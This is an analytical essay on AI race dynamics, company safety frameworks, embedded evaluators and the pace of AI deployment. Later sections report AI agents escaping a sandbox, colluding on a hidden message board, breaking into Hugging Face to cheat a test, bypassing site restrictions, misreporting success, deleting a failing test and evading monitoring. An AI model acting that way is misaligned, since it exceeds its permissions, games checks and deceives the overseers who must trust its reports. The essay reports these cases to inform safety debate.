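Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and is drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the second race makes up for the first. He likes the recruiting story but objects that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

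### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the opposite process, in which competition reduces safety. People still use it to explain why a careful team might take fewer precautions.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on its own level of safety. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

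A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also takes an extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

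s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1, meaning a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all its precautions.

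| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here, with one exception. Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

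It is always safest for teams not to know their own capability or their rivals', because a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% risk of disaster, and one who is 0.6 ahead accepts 40%.

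That last result is the best argument in the model for a careful company to get well ahead, since a big lead leaves it room to take precautions. But its entry also adds a team to the race. With four teams at full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 75%, and a fifth team raises it to 80%. The model also doesn't include companies that are careful on principle, because every team in it chooses whatever level of safety serves it best.

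Some of the assumptions fit AI in 2026 quite well. Precautions often slow companies down, as when Anthropic delayed its next training run. Companies publish benchmark scores and can try one another's products, so they are closest to the case where everyone's capability is public. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. That assumption is reasonable for a loss of control over AI but wrong for a smaller accident, after which the company at fault may lose customers to its rivals.

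The assumption of a single finish line fits less well, because companies have repeatedly overtaken one another and a company that loses one round can still compete in the next. Recursive self-improvement could change that if it let one company gain a permanent lead. The model also leaves out any benefit that one team's safety work has for another, so it rules out a race to the top by assumption and provides no evidence against one. Armstrong and colleagues do say that teams could escape the race by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

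*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for coming first and finds that players rush ahead however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, a careful company that takes the lead should count its rivals' reaction among the harms of doing so.

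### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-documented case of a safety method that spread. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the first to give answers that the second rates highly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began working on the method full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him to use real people straight away. Christiano's colleagues finished a first project with language models in 2019, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and Meta adopted it for their own chatbots.

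In 2023 Christiano defended this work against the charge that it had mainly made AI more profitable. He thought researchers could make little progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution, and that many of the more ambitious proposals needed the same ingredients. He also argued that others would have developed the method anyway once it became commercially important, and that if safety researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed more to invest in it. He guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

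His most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought human feedback was nearly the only thing that separated ChatGPT from the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would soon have built a similar system, because more than two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the only other laboratory that had one was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

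Christiano answered that a convenient chat window and a better underlying model explained most of ChatGPT's success, and that training on examples of good conversation would have worked about as well. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. Some observers believed Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, while another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

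Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than they seemed to. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into advanced AI. Both numbers are guesses, and human feedback accounts for only part of each estimated delay.

Christiano had hoped that starting early on human feedback would let researchers move on sooner to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But those methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He called this the most compelling argument against his work's impact, since researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for larger models.

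Human feedback spread to every major chatbot because it made them better products, so companies didn't need Amodei's race to the top to adopt it. The race to the top makes a difference only if it gets companies to adopt practices they would rather avoid, including several in safety frameworks.

### What happened to company safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company states which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards it will have ready before a model acquires those capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

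Some people who wanted AI development to stop thought the new policies made things worse. In 2023 Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe wrote that companies were using them to "safety-wash" the building of ever larger models. They complained that Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme end of an extreme position. They also accused people of lying if they privately wanted a halt but publicly backed the policies. Commenters replied that it isn't dishonest to campaign for a second-best measure that has a better chance. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Amodei, because a policy can make each model somewhat safer and still weaken the demand for stopping.

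Companies have since loosened the promises that would hold them back most. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment that depends partly on what its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict both changes, because a team in it gives up safety when keeping it would put the team at a disadvantage to a rival.

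In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending. He thinks a company should honour a threshold even when it believes the case shouldn't count.

The commitments that spread most easily were to test models and publish the results, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. Publication has still been useful, because outsiders can find mistakes in what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

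The public version of Anthropic's next report, from August, described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly but not doubling its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

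A company that judges whether it has reached its own thresholds can resolve every close call in its own favour without lying. Readers learned about this case only because someone outside the company had seen both versions.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

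OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies, including Anthropic, then promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Outside assessment was already spreading by then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier in the year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The race to the top that Amodei describes may therefore not fully explain the new commitments, even though they followed within days.

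Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks and company equipment in its offices and could use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove agreed kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls under each kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

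METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what such access can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. METR had secured the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to take the conclusion on trust.

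In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from knowing about capabilities. News that one company has doubled its speed is therefore the kind of information that makes rivals cut corners, while news that its safeguards work is harmless. An evaluator can publish findings about safeguards alone, but METR's most widely reported finding was about speed. The public may still need to know it, because deciding whether to slow AI requires knowing how fast it is moving.

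OpenAI's version arrived on 16 November and is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Their access is limited to agreed subjects, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training.

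NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme offers much more restricted access than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees and adds that OpenAI now refers to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He is still glad the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, and he thinks OpenAI chose its evaluators well.

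So the practice spread from Anthropic to its main rival in about two months, in a somewhat weaker form. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. An evaluator at Anthropic can embarrass the company but has no power to stop a training run.

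### Should a company with a stake in the race set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the arrangement is a mistake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company and that it can revise any that get in its way.

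Karpf's most detailed argument is about evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also sees a problem with pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing the same work beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

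Amodei's partial answer, in his essays, is that he wants the law to bind his company too. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would require a risk report at least every six months and an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Anthropic has also promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators, including how to fund them.

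This answers the charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself forever. But unless and until such a law exists, Anthropic decides whom to admit and what to redact. METR has shown little sign of capture so far, since it has twice published findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Karpf's worry about salaries, though, concerns what happens over several years, and the arrangement is only a few months old.

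### When would joining the race be worth it?

Some invented numbers help to show how the two effects compare. Suppose that a careful company, by joining the frontier, lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points through better methods and practices across the industry. But it also brings forward the date when AI becomes critically dangerous, and each month of preparation that the world loses adds half a point of risk. If the date moves forward by m months, the overall reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

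2 − 0.5 × m

A company that brings the date forward by one month lowers the risk by 1.5 points. Bringing it forward by four months leaves the risk unchanged, and bringing it forward by six months raises the risk by one point.

At half a point a month, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT would mean a loss of about 0.1 to 0.5 points, and Habryka's estimate of eight to 16 weeks would mean a loss of about 0.9 to 1.8. Joining would still be worthwhile in the example under either estimate, but only barely at 16 weeks. However, both estimates cover only one product, and a company that stays at the frontier for years releases many.

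Part of the loss is limited because a rival would have built the same capabilities anyway. A leader three months ahead of an equally fast rival brings each capability forward by only three months, a loss of 1.5 points. The loss is larger if the leader's success draws investment to the rival or the rival learns from it what works, because the rival then also moves faster than it would have alone. It is also larger if AI-assisted research lets the leader widen its lead.

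The harm from losing a month can also change over time. Amodei himself argues that extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. If each lost month now adds a full point of risk, the company's safety benefit is cancelled out once it speeds up the frontier by two months, rather than four. So a company could be wrong to push the frontier forward today even if it was right to join it several years ago.

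A careful company also doesn't have to lead. Suppose a company just behind the leader gets three-quarters of the safety benefit, or 1.5 points, and brings the date forward by only half a month. It lowers the risk by 1.25 points, while a leader that gets the full two points but brings the date forward by two months lowers it by only one. Even if Amodei is right that the race to the top works better when a careful company leads, second place could still be the safer position.

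## Does releasing AI early teach society to handle it?

A careful company at the frontier also has to decide when to release what it builds. One argument for releasing early and in small steps is that people will find each model's harms while those harms are still small, and so be better prepared for the next model. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

### Learning from the current system

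OpenAI explained its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, people can learn little from existing systems, and it makes sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that developers should make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It expects releasing a model to show how people misuse it, give society time to adapt, and bring people the benefits.

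The argument depends on the next model failing in much the same ways as the last. OpenAI partly concedes this, since it describes lessons from earlier models and other training methods as "useful but not definitive". It also says some future models may be too risky to release normally, in which case it might limit them to trusted users or release only the tools and discoveries they produce.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the statement tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a serious objection, because under iterative deployment much of the evidence about a model's harms arrives only after its release, so a company that requires proof of danger before holding a model back will nearly always release it.

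Sam Altman restated the policy in *Our principles* (2026). According to The Decoder, he wrote that the fears about GPT-2 had proved overblown but had led to iterative deployment. He also accepted that OpenAI might at some point have to work with governments and other developers to solve a safety problem before going further. In a speech earlier that year, covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, he said he wanted people to count society's resilience as part of AI safety.

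By July 2026 OpenAI was using the same term for models that the public could not use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that could work alone for very long periods and was available only for limited internal use. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

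OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

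This is a good example of learning from use, but it brought only one of the three benefits OpenAI had claimed for release, because schools, employers and governments cannot adapt to a model they have never seen.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about release because they expect people to take up AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI like other technologies that have changed the economy. A set of slides by Narayanan summarises their view that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades and that policymakers should "improve resilience, promote diffusion". Before a new capability affects the economy, somebody has to build a product, an organisation has to change how it works, and regulators often have to agree.

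Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define resilience as the ability to react well to unforeseen harms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they contrast it with trying to predict or prevent every harm. They also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

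Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so one leak can defeat it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. But resilience costs money, and they warn that governments may have to take harsher and less effective measures later if they don't invest heavily in it.

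Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse does not. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal trying to break into a company's network can use a new model the day it comes out. An AI company can also use a model for its own research long before anyone else has access. Slow adoption therefore gives institutions more time to deal with some harms than with others.

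Slow adoption also slows down learning. If a harm shows up only when many hospitals use a system, hospitals will take about as long to discover the harm as to adopt the system.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's eventual effects. Even if that is right, institutions would not necessarily have less time to prepare. A more pressing question is whether they are using that time. Narayanan's slides describe society as on track to prepare for catastrophic risks, with work left to do, but the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software makes that assessment seem too optimistic.

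### When waiting brings the answer

Two economic models give opposite advice about how fast people should adopt a technology that may be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual. In their model, each sector of the economy can use either an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back.

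A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain ≥ µ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here µ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. A sector that is stuck loses whatever it would have earned with the old technology and suffers yearly damage from the new one. Rearranging the inequality gives the largest yearly damage, L, at which a sector should still adopt. The formula is in their *Online Appendix* (2024). With one scaling constant set to 1, it becomes

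L = 1 + (ρ − gN) × [(1 − k) / (µλη) − k / (ρ − gO)]

L is a multiple of the new technology's output, k is the old technology's output as a share of the new one's, gN and gO are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

Suppose k starts at 0.8, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 5%. The new technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year, and each sector then has a 50% chance of being stuck. The table shows L for two growth rates of the new technology.

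| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | L if it grows 3% a year | L if it grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| 30 | 5% | 4.04 | 3.22 |

At 3% growth, only sectors where possible damage is below 63% of the new technology's output should adopt it immediately. Each year without damage is evidence that the technology is safe, so this threshold rises and more sectors should adopt. It rises by 30 percentage points in the first decade and by 230 in the third. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up, which economists call a convex path.

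In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find, surprisingly, that if damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. The last column illustrates this, with L after 20 years at 1.60 for the faster technology and 1.72 for the slower one. A better technology earns more, but a sector that cannot get rid of it also suffers damage that grows faster. Where the damage is small, faster growth is still a reason to adopt sooner, as the first two rows show.

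Companies left to themselves will adopt AI too fast, because other people bear part of the damage it causes. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively propose combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. Sector limits can distinguish between a film studio and a power grid, which a single tax would treat alike.

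### When only use brings the answer

In this formula, µ falls with every year without a disaster, however few sectors have adopted the technology, so a society that adopts slowly learns as much as one that adopts quickly. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the conclusion depends on this assumption. If regulators learn about harms only from real use, there is generally a case for adopting AI faster, so that people can discover the harms and respond. Gans finds the case stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

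Gans has ordinary social harms in mind. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Laboratory tests could have shown whether a chatbot can write a passable school essay, but not what teachers would do about homework once every pupil had a chatbot.

This example separately varies how people learn about a tool and whether its harm is reversible. The tool is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. At full adoption, it provides 10 in benefits a year if harmless and does 20 in harm a year if harmful. Society can either adopt it fully at once or restrict it to a tenth of its users until people know which it is. If people learn with time, they find out after four years under either policy. If they learn from use, they need the equivalent of one year of full adoption,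 which takes ten years at a tenth of the scale. If harm is irreversible, a harmful tool also leaves lasting harm of 200 after full adoption, or 20 after limited adoption. The table shows the average loss, counting both harm suffered and benefits missed.

| How people learn | Harm | Adopt fully at once | Start with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Reversible | 40 | 22 |
| From use | Reversible | 10 | 55 |
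| With time | Irreversible | 140 | 32 |
| From use | Irreversible | 110 | 65 |

Full adoption is the better choice only in the second row. There, society discovers the harm after the same total amount of use at either speed, so the total harm is the same and going slowly only delays the benefits. In the last row, people still learn only from use, but most of what they learn comes too late to help. With these numbers, starting small becomes the better choice once the lasting loss from full adoption exceeds 100.

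So how quickly AI should spread depends on the system. A school can withdraw a homework tool that turns out badly, and nobody will know how it turns out until pupils use it. Gans's argument is much weaker for a model whose weights are published, because the company cannot take them back. It is weaker still for a model that might escape its developer's control, because people can learn about that risk without releasing the model to the public.

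Society can also learn from using a technology without adopting it everywhere. Gans himself, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether a system can go straight to the public or should start in a sandbox, then release or withdraw sandboxed systems based on the results. They find that this works better than a tax on expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes.

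A sandbox helps only if a system behaves there as it would elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's actual purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them in the opposite direction.

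The agents behaved better in real use than in the test, so the error was reassuring in this case. But when a test's result depends on what the agent infers is being measured, the test could also make a dangerous model look safe. The gap between test and use supports Gans's premise that some things become apparent only in use. Monitored use by a few hundred people, however, may be enough to reveal many of them without releasing the model to everyone.

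### Where the lessons of 2026 came from

The most serious failures of 2026 came to light inside the AI companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test would score them so that they could cheat on it.

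OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which is a useful lesson for other developers.

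The public versions of OpenAI's models had more protection than the agents in these tests. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The company had also been monitoring the written reasoning of many models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

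Anthropic reported milder problems in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic found minimal impact in the cases it had identified and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

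These incidents all arose in evaluations or internal use, so delaying public release alone would not have prevented them. They are also weak evidence for public release, because the companies learned from them without it. They fit OpenAI's newer, narrower version of iterative deployment, except that Hugging Face and the government agencies had not agreed to take part in a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

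Public release did let independent researchers measure how often AI agents misbehave, because people were already using the tools. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents for real programming work. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the set. At these rates, a programmer who runs 50 sessions a month would meet each problem about once a month. Gans's argument works best for small, recoverable harms like these.

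### Have rules, audits and habits kept up?

Early release helps society only if people act on what they learn. Some uses of AI have spread faster than their safeguards, as happened with the Model Context Protocol.

The rules are starting to move towards the stages of AI development where the 2026 incidents happened. After Anthropic's October account, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). OpenAI has asked California to update SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law. In *Pacing our model development*, it says the law should require developers to watch for serious incidents while they train and evaluate frontier models.

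Audits are further behind. METR wants independent investigators to establish what an agent did, whether it tried to deceive people, whether a particular training run had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so many long transcripts to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. They still learned a good deal that the public would not otherwise have known, and OpenAI twice invited them back when they needed more data.

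Habits inside the companies may matter most, because staff there see the warnings first. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, other staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant. The agents built a new board within days, and OpenAI did not connect their activity to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first warning.

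OpenAI has since connected its monitors to alarms that page researchers and security engineers. When one of the most severe alarms goes off, they have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the agents are doing.

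## When is extra time worth its cost?

OpenAI took eight weeks to understand its first warning, which could be far too long with more capable agents. People who want to slow AI argue that developers need time to find and fix such problems before they build anything stronger.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, gives the simplest form of the argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. At each stage, he argues, developers have to learn enough to be sure that their next systems won't destroy humanity. If they move on too soon, everybody dies. AI systems can do much of the research, which helps because human researchers are few and slow, but even AI systems need some time. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that developers could realistically move on too soon, yet opposes any slowdown, is saying of those cases that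 "our plan is to die".

If slowing AI development might turn out to be necessary, people need to be able to do it. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes". The argument for it doesn't depend on a high probability of disaster or require anyone to slow down today.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI companies to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow to about 50, but revised that to 85 after reading Amodei's November essay. Häggström wants the car to stop. Amodei considers a stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Even if Häggström is right, a stop helps only if people use the time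 to find out where the dangers are.

### The price of a year

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly, but he also feels the harm of delay. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A society that launches too late can still launch next year, but the people who died while it waited won't benefit.

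Waiting also leaves everyone exposed to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters that advanced AI might help prevent. Carlsmith uses about 0.1% a year as the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. That risk could rise during a slowdown if existing AI models make biological weapons easier to produce. Other drawbacks, such as giving too much power to whoever enforces the slowdown, depend on how people carry it out.

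### What people could do with the time

How much alignment research gets done in an extra year depends on whether people or AI systems do it. Carlsmith expects the harder versions of the alignment problem to take a very long time if people do all the work. Research could go much faster if AI systems do most of it, but that requires capable models and a lot of compute, so a slowdown that switched off the data centres would also stop the AI-run research.

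Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that even the smartest people alive could solve alignment. They would use extra time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade with biological brains, because scientists would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer could avoid some of these delays, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that.

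Better security depends more on effort than on stronger models. The backlog of flaws in open-source software suggests that defenders could use a slowdown well, as long as somebody pays for the repairs.

Laws mostly need calendar time. Officials can draft a bill in advance, but hearings, votes and court cases take months or years however good the models are. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. By contrast, he writes, AI models have gone in four years from hardly managing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

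The public also needs time to see what AI does, argue about it and vote. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. If companies choose both the pace and the rules, voters have nothing to decide, and extra time is of little use to them.

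International agreements are probably the slowest. Carlsmith cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one precedent for controlling AI. It took about twelve years to negotiate before it opened for signature in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. AI could help with the technical work, for example by finding ways to check how a data centre is using its chips.

It is harder to see how AI could make rival governments trust each other. If an international body had to approve each new frontier model, its inspectors might need to see the developer's most valuable secrets, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach China. Carlsmith thinks a purely national regulator could avoid much of this problem, but he knows of no good answer for rival countries. Researchers could look for one now, whether or not anybody slows down.

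### Would a pause in 2023 have been wasted?

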